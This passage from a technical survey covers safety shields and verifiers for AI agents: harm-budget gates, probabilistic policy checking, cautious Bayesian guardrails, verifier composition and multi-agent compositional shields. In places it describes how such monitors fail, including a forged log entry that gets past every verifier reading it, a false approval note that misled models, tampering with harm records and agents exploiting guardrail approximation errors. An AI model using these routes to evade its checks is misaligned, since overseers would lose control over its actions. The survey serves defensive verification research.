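With 492 logged episodes and a harm budget of 5 per cent, the threshold may let through at most 23 harmful episodes. The expected rate of harm in a new episode is then within the budget, if new episodes are statistically interchangeable with the logged ones. That condition is likely to fail when an operator changes the model or an attacker changes tactics. The bound holds on average over possible sets of logs, so a threshold chosen from one set can exceed the budget. It covers only a gate that stops the agent permanently, because letting the agent try again after a refusal creates episodes unlike those in the logs.

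Yu and colleagues warn against setting the harm budget per step rather than per episode. If every episode has 20 steps and one of them leaks data, 5 per cent of steps are harmful but 100 per cent of episodes are. They tested this on 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. A gate calibrated on the rate of harmful steps met its target, but at three of four settings the share of harmful episodes was the same as with no gate, 13.3 or 22.5 per cent depending on the setting. Gates calibrated on whole episodes kept the average rate of harmful episodes within the budget, but when the budget was strict they did so by stopping almost every episode.

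### Combining uncertain facts

All of these bounds on the agent's actions assume that the facts about the current state are known, but facts supplied by a detector are uncertain too. The simplest response is to treat a fact as true if the detector gives it a probability above some threshold and false otherwise, but this discards information. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45 per cent chance of containing company secrets and another a 25 per cent chance. With a threshold of 50 per cent, both count as harmless. If an outgoing email draws on both messages, the chance that it contains a secret could be as high as 70 per cent.

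*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) keeps the probabilities and carries them through the policy's rules. It uses policies written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones. For example, a copied file is sensitive if the original was, a merged file is sensitive if either part was, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

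In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. A is sensitive with probability 0.9, B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the redacted version of A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

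The errors may well be related, however. If the redaction tool fails only on the kind of data in A, the redacted A is sensitive with a probability of 0.1. If B is sensitive only in the other cases, the two risks don't overlap and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest that any relationship between the errors can give. A policy that blocks emails at a risk of 30 per cent would block this one, but would let it through if the risk were calculated by assuming independence.

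To find the worst case in general, Solko-Breslin and colleagues assign a probability to every combination of true and false facts and maximise the total probability of the unsafe combinations. The constraints are the rules and the known probability of each initial fact. This is a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem, but its size doubles with each added fact. They therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, and require these numbers to form a positive semidefinite matrix, as those from any real distribution do. Some matrices that meet this requirement don't correspond to any real distribution, so the resulting bound can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

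They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the benchmark Intercode and 377 agent runs from the benchmark ATBench. They judged that an action should be blocked if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. The method blocked every action it should have, at all three thresholds they tried. At least 98 per cent of its blocks were correct. It took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for related errors. On a third set of tasks, which had more complicated dependencies, it was slower than Praline, taking 1.9 seconds against 0.3.

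It missed nothing, as the proof guarantees. A simulation that assumed independence is a more informative comparison, and it caught only 60 to 70 per cent of the Intercode cases. Most of that shortfall arose because the detectors' probabilities were ranges and the simulation drew values from within each range instead of using the upper end. A later run that used the upper ends caught 83 to 96 per cent, so the assumption of independence accounted for a loss of 4 to 17 percentage points.

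Assuming independence can also lead to unnecessary blocks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, and this lowered the worst-case probability of harm. Their method could use that information, and at the strictest threshold 98 per cent of its blocks were correct, compared with 61 per cent for the simulation.

These results measure how well the method calculates the bound, not how many real leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the detector ranges at random and themselves added the final sending step to the Intercode tasks. They also left out terminal tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because they couldn't compute the exact answer for comparison. On long runs that merge many files, the bound can reach 100 per cent, which makes it useless. For example, if 50 files each have a 2 per cent chance of being sensitive,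 the upper bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100 per cent, but the actual chance would be 64 per cent if the files were independent.

The probabilities come from testing each tool on labelled examples. If a redaction tool makes no errors in 300 tests, for instance, its failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't raise this rate, either because the tool reads only trusted input or because it withstands manipulation. A detector that reads untrusted text must withstand manipulation for this assumption to hold, and they don't test whether it does.

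### The most cautious plausible theory

An engineer who supplies the rules or the list of outcomes has already decided how the environment works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start instead from many rival theories of the environment. Each theory gets a prior probability, and each observation raises or lowers it by Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues judge an action by the highest estimate of harm among the theories that remain plausible, because averaging the estimates can hide a plausible theory that predicts disaster.

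They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the first three of these four theories are plausible:

| Theory | Current probability | Estimated harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 60% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% |

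The average estimate of the probability of harm is 6.9 per cent, so a guardrail that applies a 10 per cent limit to the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail rejects it because theory 3 is plausible and the probability of harm under that theory is 60 per cent.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior probability p. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If α is smaller than δp, the true theory stays among the plausible ones throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This bound depends on the choice of prior, unlike Baheri and Wei's confidence sets, which hold whatever the true probabilities of the outcomes on the engineer's list are.

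Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent has up to 25 pulls and learns the arms' payouts as it plays. Because there are 1,024 theories with equal priors, a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With middling values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths. When α exceeds about 0.001, the proof guarantees nothing for this machine. The experiment gives little evidence that a single value of α can make the guardrail useful and also preserve the guarantee.

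One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so evidence cannot distinguish them. With a small α, both remain plausible. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first tampering attempt, before the records become unreliable.

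Outside toy problems, there are far too many theories to list, and the guardrail would have to search them before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the search. The proof doesn't cover errors in that approximation, and they ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit those errors.

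## Combining verifiers around one agent

The file-editing agent might have one verifier that checks permissions, another that checks the order of calls, and a classifier that looks for personal data in outgoing messages. The simplest way to combine them is to execute an action only if all of them certify it. With n verifiers, the combined shield permits the intersection of their admissible sets:

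D(s) = D₁(s) ∩ D₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Dₙ(s)

If each verifier is sound for its own specification, an action that all of them allow violates none of the specifications. Different teams can therefore write and test their verifiers separately. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, comes with machine-checked proofs that adding a rule never turns a refusal into an admission and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

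However, each extra verifier can only remove actions, so the combined shield blocks at least as many safe actions as any one of its verifiers does. It can also leave the agent with no permitted action in a state where each verifier alone would permit at least one.

### Two reasonable rules in conflict

Suppose two departments each add a rule for the file-editing agent. Production is "open" once the agent has used chmod to gain write permission there.

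- Operations: if production is open and its owners don't know, the agent must notify them with send before it does anything else.
- Privacy: the agent must not call send while production is open, because it could leak files.

The agent reads the change request, obtains confirmation and proposes chmod. The operations verifier certifies the call because a notice can follow it. The privacy verifier certifies it because a write can follow it. Once production is open, the two verifiers have no action in common:

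| Production | Owners notified | Operations permits | Privacy permits | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | All six tools | All six tools | All six tools |
| Open | No | send | Everything except send | Nothing |
| Closed | Yes | All six tools | All six tools | All six tools |
| Open | Yes | All six tools | Everything except send | Everything except send |

Even HALT is missing from the second row, because halting would leave production open without the owners' knowledge.

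One remedy is to rank the rules and drop the lower-ranked one when two conflict. If privacy ranks higher, the agent makes its change without notifying anyone. The agent can continue, but the shield no longer guarantees the lower-ranked rule, so ranking suits courtesies better than safety requirements. ShieldAgent's learned weights are a softer form of ranking, in which several minor rules can together outweigh a major one.

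Another remedy is to synthesise one shield for both rules, as Corsi and colleagues do when two obstacles require incompatible moves. The deletion algorithm removes the state in the second row, so the new shield refuses chmod until the agent has notified the owners. The agent can read the request, send the notice, open production and write without breaking either rule. Neither verifier could have enforced this order alone, because the order depends on both rules and each verifier has only one.

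This works only if the algorithm treats the second row as a failure. If the designers add HALT to every D(s), as Baheri and Wei do, that state always has a permitted action, so the algorithm keeps the state. The agent can then still open production too early and have to halt, safely but without finishing the task. To prevent this, the joint specification must also require that the agent can still finish. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) includes this requirement in its security objective, which says that every admitted run must obey the policy and remain completable. In its model, groups of rules compose independently if they share no actions, logs or policies. The two rules here both govern send, so someone has to check them together.

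Joint synthesis can take a lot of computation. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) translates temporal policies into automata, and the number of states in its automaton for "A and B" is the number for A times the number for B. Ten policies with three states each therefore need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states when combined, but only 30 as separate monitors. The separate monitors are enough to detect violations, because a run satisfies all ten policies exactly when it satisfies each one. Designers need the larger automaton to find conflicts between policies in advance.

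The remaining option is to abstain whenever the intersection is empty. This needs no joint computation but requires a safe way to stop. In the example, someone has to close production or notify its owners. The operator also learns of the conflict only after the agent reaches it.

Designers can detect some permanent blocks before deployment. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, compares each rule with the definition of the tool it guards. In two customer-service domains, it found nine cases in which a rule would have permanently blocked its tool because the rule depended on an argument the tool doesn't accept.

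### Errors that add and errors that multiply

Suppose four verifiers each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of safe actions and their errors are independent. The probability that all four admit a safe action is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If they always refuse the same safe actions, the probability is 95 per cent, and if no two ever refuse the same one, it is 80 per cent.

Dependence matters far more for missed violations. When four verifiers check the same requirement, an unsafe action gets through only if all four miss it. If each misses 10 per cent of unsafe actions independently, one unsafe action in 10,000 gets through. If they all miss the same actions, 10 per cent get through and the three extra verifiers add nothing.

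A shared weakness that affects few unsafe actions can cause most of the verifiers' combined misses. Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe actions get past all four verifiers because of a forged log entry, and the verifiers' other misses are independent. Each verifier still misses 10 per cent overall, but together they miss about 5 per cent, which is 500 times the rate if all their misses were independent. Adding more verifiers that read the same log would not reduce the combined rate.

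Verifiers often share the facts in the abstract state, the text they read, or the language model that judges it, so they can fail together. Ray's false note about an administrator's approval misled most of the models in the test, so a shield that required several of them to agree would probably have helped little against it. A classifier and a database lookup are less likely to fail together, unless the attacker can also write to the database.

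Developers can measure how much the verifiers' errors overlap by running them all on the same unsafe actions and counting the actions that every verifier misses. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe actions gets past all of them requires about 30,000 unsafe examples, with at least one verifier catching each. Multiplying the individual error rates avoids this testing, but it assumes that the errors are independent, which is what the test is meant to check.

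If four verifiers check the same requirement, the shield could also admit an action when any three approve it. With the independent error rates above, it would admit 98.6 per cent of safe actions instead of 81 per cent, and 0.37 per cent of unsafe ones instead of 0.01 per cent. Voting is a bad idea when the verifiers check different requirements, because the outvoted verifier may be the only one that checks the requirement being violated.

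### Risk and refusals over a whole task

Errors also accumulate over time. If the probability of harm at each of 100 steps is at most 0.001, the probability of harm at one or more of them is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This bound holds even if the steps are not independent. The sum counts a run with harm at two steps twice, so it may overestimate the overall probability but cannot underestimate it.

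If 100 steps are independent and each has a risk of 0.001, the total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, so the bound of 10 per cent from adding the risks is only slightly too high. In Yu and colleagues' example, one leak occurs in every 20-step episode, so the total risk equals the bound of 100 per cent. At 1,000 steps with a risk of 0.001 each, the bound is also 100 per cent and therefore useless.

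Wrong refusals build up in the same way. If a verifier wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe actions independently, the chance that a 20-step task has no wrong refusals is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For the four verifiers that each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of them, the chance is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

An agent can often recover from a refusal by proposing something else, so these figures are not task success rates. Real refusals also tend to cluster. The shell-command verifier that doesn't recognise "--colour" refuses it every time, so it interrupts all the tasks that use this option and no others. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of a wrong refusal and the steps are not assumed to be independent, anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent of 20-step tasks could avoid a wrong refusal.

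### Permitted calls that add up to a violation

Verifiers that check calls one at a time can judge every call correctly and still miss a violation. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent reads a file, transforms the data and emails the result, and no single-step rule catches the leak. In the following version, the agent may read customer files, edit its own notes and email an approved vendor, but must not send customer data outside the company.

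| Step | Call | Check of the call alone | Record kept by a stateful verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer list | Allow | Value 1 is confidential |
| 2 | Summarise value 1 in a notes file | Allow | Value 2 comes from value 1, so it is confidential |
| 3 | Email value 2 to the vendor | Allow | Value 2 is confidential, so refuse |

Intersecting separate verifiers for files, notes and emails doesn't help, because each permits the call it checks. The email verifier needs a fact from step 1.

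A verifier could stop the leak using only the fact that the agent "has read confidential data", but it would also stop the agent from later emailing the vendor a public price list. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' calls, has a monitor that records a label for each admitted call and the earlier values the call used, along with the order of the calls and counters. With these records, a verifier can refuse the notes and allow the price list. The list of earlier values has to be complete, though. If the language model retypes a customer's name from its transcript and the call doesn't list value 1 as a source, the label is lost.

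Other policies depend on particular values. *Sapien* (2026), another policy engine, compiles a policy into an automaton and stores the current position together with values from earlier calls. In its example, an agent has to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounting department and answer a question from Bob. Two runs can reach the same position with different stored values, and the engine may then permit different calls in each.

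*Tether* also proves that a refused action leaves the monitor's state unchanged. Verifiers that keep separate records should update them only after all the verifiers have allowed the action. Otherwise, a verifier that limits the number of emails could count messages that the privacy verifier refused, and later block a permitted one. *LEANGUARD* supports rules that allow a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an uncertain response. To enforce such a rule, the verifier has to count an admitted call even if its response is lost, since the call may have succeeded.

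### Checking families of properties separately

Agentproof takes an agent's workflow graph from one of four programming frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. The graph's nodes are steps such as model calls, tools and human reviews. Six structural checks look for faults such as dead ends, and a separate part checks temporal policies.

The structural and policy checks find different faults. In an example by Xavier and colleagues, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Because the agent never sends those emails, it can't break a rule against sending unreviewed ones, so only the structural check finds the fault. If a workflow is fully connected but can still send emails without review, only the policy check finds the fault.

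Xavier and colleagues tested this on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with mistakes included on purpose. Five had structural defects and ten had no human review step. These figures show that the checks can find such faults, but Xavier and colleagues don't claim that they show how common the faults are. Some of the ten were low-risk and arguably needed no review. The basic check for human review is weak because it passes if the graph has a review step anywhere, even on a path that leads to no sensitive tool. An optional version checks every path to the sensitive tools.

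For temporal policies, Agentproof combines the graph with a policy's automaton and searches all the paths. The search found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow did not reveal. Because it treats every conditional branch as possible, it can also report violations on paths that no real run would take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The policies can also be too weak. The deployment policy requires an approval at some point after the deployment, so an agent that deploys first and gets approval later complies.

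*AgentVerify* divides 23 templates for temporal rules into four families: memory, tool calls, calls to external skills, and human interaction. Fang compared seven methods on 15 synthetic scenarios. Checking the complete recorded run against the rules scored 86.67 per cent, while checking conditions immediately before and after each action scored 80.00 per cent. The difference was one scenario and was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). According to *AgentVerify*, checking each action did well because many of the scenarios involved violations by a single action.

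A variant that divided the agent into components and combined partial proofs scored significantly worse than checking the complete run. This is weak evidence against splitting up the proof, partly because the significance tests treat three repeats of the same scenarios as independent observations. None of the seven methods checked the families one at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure what separate checking would lose.

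The best-scoring method analyses a run after it has ended, so it cannot refuse an action. AgentVerify's runtime monitor, which could act as part of a shield, scored 6.67 per cent. Fang attributes this score to violations that span more steps than the monitor tracks. Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentVerify study as having a high risk of bias.

### The case for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs three separately certified layers. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and not to disturb residents during rest periods.

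- The user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the home's policies.
- The operational layer checks current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms. The operational layer assumes this and guarantees that the robot operates only in conditions it is certified for. The functional layer assumes the robot stays within those conditions and guarantees no collisions. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, proves each part safe under stated assumptions, then proves that the other parts meet those assumptions. It can also link separate agents.

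Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because information becomes available at different times. They require a check of intent before the robot observes anything, when it has only the instruction, a check of the environment after its sensors have provided the state of the building, and a check of movement during execution, when its path becomes available. They conclude that a design with fewer than three stages either fails one of these requirements or contains the three stages in a less visible form.

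Bensalem and colleagues concede that a single component can do all three checks if it does them in order, though they count this as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. Their argument therefore supports checking at three different times, but it doesn't justify certifying each layer separately. Their reason for separate certification is that auditors can test a layer more easily if its boundary is explicit.

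Even the need to check at three separate times depends on how they state the first requirement. They justify it by noting that physical actions are often irreversible, which is a reason to check intent before the robot acts, but not before it observes. A robot could look at the corridor, check its instructions and the conditions together, and only then move. The file-editing agent needs three layers even less, because it has no continuous movement to control.

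### Testing the bound

Bensalem and colleagues count a run as safe if all three guarantees hold. For illustration, they assume that the user, operational and functional layers fail in 5, 10 and 8 per cent of runs. These rates add up to 23 per cent, so at least 77 per cent of runs are safe. The reasoning is the same as for 100 steps, and it doesn't require the failures to be independent.

The sum counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. To correct this, one adds back the overlaps. Writing f for a failure rate and U, O and F for the layers, the exact formula is

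P(safe) = 1 − (f_U + f_O + f_F) + (f_UO + f_UF + f_OF) − f_UOF

where f_UO is the share of runs in which both U and O fail, and f_UOF the share in which all three do. Bensalem and colleagues give four ways to calculate the result:

| Calculation | Extra inputs | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates only | None | 0.770 | A valid lower bound |
| Adding the overlaps of pairs | 2% for each pair | 0.830 | An upper bound |
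| Full formula | 0.4% for all three | 0.826 | Exact for these inputs |
| Chain rule | Conditional success rates of 94% and 96% | 0.857 | Exact for other inputs |

They mistakenly present the second result as a lower bound. It is an upper bound, because it leaves out the final subtraction, and their own exact figure is lower. In the extreme case where all three layers fail in the same 10 per cent of runs, the true probability of safety is 90 per cent, but the second calculation gives 1 − 0.3 + 0.3, or 100 per cent.

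The mistake is easy to fix because all three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them do, so f_UOF is at most 2 per cent here. Subtracting this 0.02 from 0.830 gives a valid lower bound of 0.81, which is still better than 0.77.

Both calculations are exact, so the third and fourth results should be equal, but they differ because their inputs contradict each other. The chain rule multiplies the user layer's success rate by each later layer's success rate when all earlier layers have succeeded, which gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96. With the stated failure rates, the operational layer's 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 per cent of runs, not 2 per cent. The higher figure of 0.857 is therefore not evidence that the chain rule gives a tighter certificate.

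Strengthening other layers can sometimes compensate for a weaker one, although Bensalem and colleagues claim that it can't. If the operational layer's success rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent, raising the other two to 99 per cent gives a lower bound of 0.73 on the probability that the whole system is safe, compared with 0.77 originally. If it falls only to 85 per cent, the same improvement gives 0.83. But the whole system can never be safe more often than its weakest layer succeeds.

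They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these rates from an agent's runs, because each step depends on earlier ones. Unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate, the estimates also become invalid when an operator replaces the language model.

The formulas also count a run as unsafe if any layer fails, even if another layer prevents the harm. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's physics that shares no parameters with the language model. If a misleading instruction then gets a dangerous route past the user layer, the robot can still stop before it hits someone.

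## Combining the shields of several agents

Suppose two file-editing agents share a workspace, each with its own shield. One agent deletes a file, and the other then calls send. If a single agent had made both calls, its shield would have blocked the sequence, but here each shield records only its own agent's calls, so both go through. One shield that received both agents' calls would block the sequence, but as the number of agents grows, constructing such a shield soon requires too much computation.

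### One shield for the whole group

A central shield treats the group as a single agent. Its state contains every agent's variables, and each action is a joint action, with one choice per agent. The deletion algorithm works unchanged on this larger game. The result is the most permissive shield for the group, because it can permit any safe combination of choices.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a platoon of cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and an agent drives each of the others, following the car ahead. Once a second, each agent accelerates by 2 m/s², brakes by 2 m/s² or keeps its speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. The distance from each car to the next must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

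If speeds are counted in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 safe states, three have 162 million, and ten have more than 10³². With nine agents, there are also 3⁹, or 19,683, joint actions to check in each state.

At every step, a central shield also has to receive each agent's state and proposed action, then send back its decisions before any agent acts. If a message arrives late in a vehicle platoon, all the vehicles have to wait for it or drive unchecked.

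### Local shields and hidden states

Brorholt and colleagues avoid both drawbacks by giving each agent a local shield that uses only the variables its agent observes. Together, the local shields form a distributed shield, which needs no messages at run time.

Let obsᵢ(s) be the part of the global state s that agent i observes, and let φ be the set of safe global states. Many global states can look the same to the agent, so a local state o counts as safe only if all of them are safe:

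o is safe for agent i if every s with obsᵢ(s) = o is in φ

In agent i's local game, the environment controls the hidden variables and all the other agents. Postᵢ(o, aᵢ) contains every observation that could follow action aᵢ, for any values of the hidden variables and any actions by the other agents. The deletion algorithm computes the agent's winning set and shield from this much smaller game.

An example from Brorholt and colleagues shows why *every* hidden state has to be safe. Two agents each control one bit and see only that bit. Both bits start at 0, and each agent can leave its bit alone or change it to 1. Only the state (1, 1) is unsafe.

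| Agent 1's bit | Possible global states | Is at least one safe? | Are all safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Yes | No |

If one safe possibility were enough, both shields would permit a change to 1, and the agents could reach (1, 1) by changing their bits at the same time. Under the stricter rule, each shield permits only 0. This is safe, but it also rules out (1, 0) and (0, 1), which a central shield would allow.

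If every agent has a local shield of this kind, the group is safe. Any unsafe global state would appear to some agent as an unsafe local state, which that agent's shield prevents it from reaching. Local shields also can't block each other as the operations and privacy verifiers did, because each one restricts a different agent's choice. However, a local shield often doesn't exist.

### The car behind

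Brorholt and colleagues number the cars from back to front. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and its shield should keep that gap within the limits. Such a shield exists for car 1, at the back, but not for the other followers.

When two cars collide in this model, both stop and no longer respond to their agents. Car 2 cannot prevent car 1 from hitting it. Once car 2 is stuck, the car ahead can reverse into it or drive more than 200 metres away. Because car 2 doesn't observe the gap behind it, a collision from behind is possible in every state of its local game, so the deletion algorithm deletes every state. Letting car 2 observe that gap wouldn't help, since it still couldn't control car 1.

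Car 1's own shield already stops it from hitting car 2, so we can add this as an assumption when constructing car 2's shield. The assumption rules out collisions from behind in car 2's local game, which is enough for a shield to exist. The same argument applies to car 3, using the guarantee from car 2's shield, and so on up to the front car.

### The assume-guarantee theorem

Brorholt and colleagues generalize this by extending assume-guarantee reasoning to shields. The designer splits the global requirement into one guarantee per agent, so that φ = φ₁ ∩ φ₂ ∩ … ∩ φₙ, and puts the agents in order. Agent i may rely only on the guarantees of the agents before it, φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁.

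For each agent i in turn, the designer restricts the system with the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁, then computes a local shield that enforces φᵢ in the restricted system. According to the theorem, if this succeeds for every agent, the local shields together guarantee φ.

The proof goes through the agents in order:

1. Agent 1's shield relies on nobody, so φ₁ holds whatever the other agents do.
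2. Suppose the first i − 1 shields together ensure φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. They can't permit anything that the most permissive shield for those guarantees forbids. The actual system therefore has no behaviour that was missing from the system used to compute agent i's shield.
3. Removing possible behaviour from a system can't create a new route to an unsafe state. Agent i's shield therefore still ensures φᵢ in the actual system.

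Repeating the last two steps up to agent n gives all the guarantees, and their intersection is φ.

In the shared workspace, one agent could guarantee that it never deletes anything. The second agent's shield could then permit send without knowing what the first agent has done, as long as the second agent has not deleted anything itself.

### How much time this saves

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. They then cut the maximum gap between cars from 200 to 50 metres. On this reduced problem, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the distributed one took 3 seconds.

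With the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute. The nine followers in a platoon of ten cars all have the same kind of view and the same requirement, so one computation was enough for all of them. Some of the saving comes from this symmetry. Nine different vehicles would need nine computations, though the time would still grow only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

The guarantees also simplify learning. When no car can be hit from behind, an agent's observations depend on the cars ahead but not on those behind. Brorholt and colleagues can therefore train the agents one at a time from front to back, which they call cascading learning. Each agent learns to keep its own gap small, and a run is scored by the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds, where lower is better.

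Random choices had an average cost of 71,871, which corresponds to an average gap of about 80 metres. A single learner that chose for all nine cars at once, with the same shields, did only slightly better. Cascading learning reduced the cost to 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. The shielded policies did not violate the requirement in any run.

They also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a common multi-agent learning algorithm, and penalised every unsafe step. The cost often stayed above 100,000, mostly because of the penalties. The best MAPPO policy reached 16,854, lower than any shielded policy, by driving very close and accepting some risk of a crash. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shields alone, because the MAPPO agents also used a different learning method, with default settings.

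A second, less symmetric case study has ten chemical production units that pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each agent sees only a timer and the volume in its own tank, and it can open or close the flows into its tank but not those out of it. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

Unit 9 can't guarantee on its own that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer takes. It also needs material from the units upstream. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require every unit to avoid running empty, starting with the three that get all their material from outside suppliers. Computing the distributed shield took less than a second. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single learner with the same shields and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

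The platoon's guarantees were already part of the global requirement, but the designers had to add some for the plant. The original rules allowed a tank in the middle of the network to run empty, but the distributed shield does not.

### Promises that go round in a circle

The order matters because agents that rely on each other's promises can all keep them and still cause harm. Suppose each agent in the two-bit example promises that its bit is 0 whenever the other's bit is 0. In the unsafe state (1, 1), both agents keep their promises because neither condition applies. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest assume-guarantee rule for two components, which excludes circular reasoning.

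Adding time to the promises can fix them. Suppose each agent promises that its bit will be 0 at step t + 1 if the other's bit has been 0 at every step up to t. Both bits start at 0, and if both have been 0 up to step t, the promises ensure that both are 0 at step t + 1. By induction, they stay at 0 for ever. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper on computer networks, cites 1981 work by Misra and Chandy for this kind of argument.

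The induction requires that the promises hold at the start and that each promise depend only on what the other agents did in earlier steps, not on what they do in the same step. The promises must also be safety properties, which means that any violation happens at some specific step. If two agents each promise to confirm a payment eventually, provided the other eventually does, both can wait forever without breaking a promise. The induction can't rule this out because there is no step at which a failure first occurs.

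Circular promises are useful when the platoon drives on a ring road. Every car then has another behind it, so no car can come first in the order. But if no collision has happened so far, every shield can keep its car from hitting the one ahead during the coming second. The induction works as long as a collision changes how a car moves only from the following step onwards.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from circular promises. Their contract consists of one promise per agent, written in temporal logic, and the promises together must imply the global requirement. A modified deletion algorithm then looks for a non-empty set of permitted actions for each agent, R₁ to Rₙ. It keeps a state x only if no promise is broken in x and such sets exist with

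Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every joint action a in R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Here W is the set of states that remain, and x also records the status of each promise. The agents can then choose independently, because every combination of permitted choices leads back into W. The safety proof proceeds by induction over time, starting from a state in W.

Their introductory example has the same structure as the two bits, with a reward that favours (1, 0). Agent 2 promises always to choose 0, so agent 1 is free to choose 1. Brorholt and colleagues' method could do the same by putting agent 2 first, so the example shows that promises are useful, but not that circular ones are.

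To allow circularity, Adalat and colleagues compute the shield on the joint state of all the agents, which local shields were meant to avoid. They also tested a platoon, but with only two followers, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20. In three of their six environments, no set of ordinary, independent local shields could enforce the requirement. One was a warehouse where a robot carrying a shelf and another blocking its way must make compatible moves in the same step. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than those with ordinary local shields. The results come from three training runs per setting.

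### Dividing the space instead

Earlier multi-agent shields kept some communication and tried to limit how many agents one shield had to consider. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a central shield with what they call factored shields. The central shield corrects an unsafe joint action by changing as few agents' choices as possible, but the researchers could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

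Each factored shield covers one region, such as a 3 × 3 block of the grid, and monitors the agents inside it. An agent can cross into another region only if the shields on both sides of the border allow it. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. With two agents, these delays were small. On four maps, the average journey took 4 to 17 per cent more steps than with the central shield.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried factored shields on two navigation tasks with four agents. During 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Shielded agents never collided, but they earned less reward in the second task. Brorholt and colleagues point out that factored shields help only if few agents interact. Each shield must handle as many agents as its region may hold, so shields for crowded regions become as hard to build as a central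 shield.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next k steps. Shields merge when agents come close and split again when the agents separate. Agents therefore don't have to wait at a border just because two shields lack information about each other.

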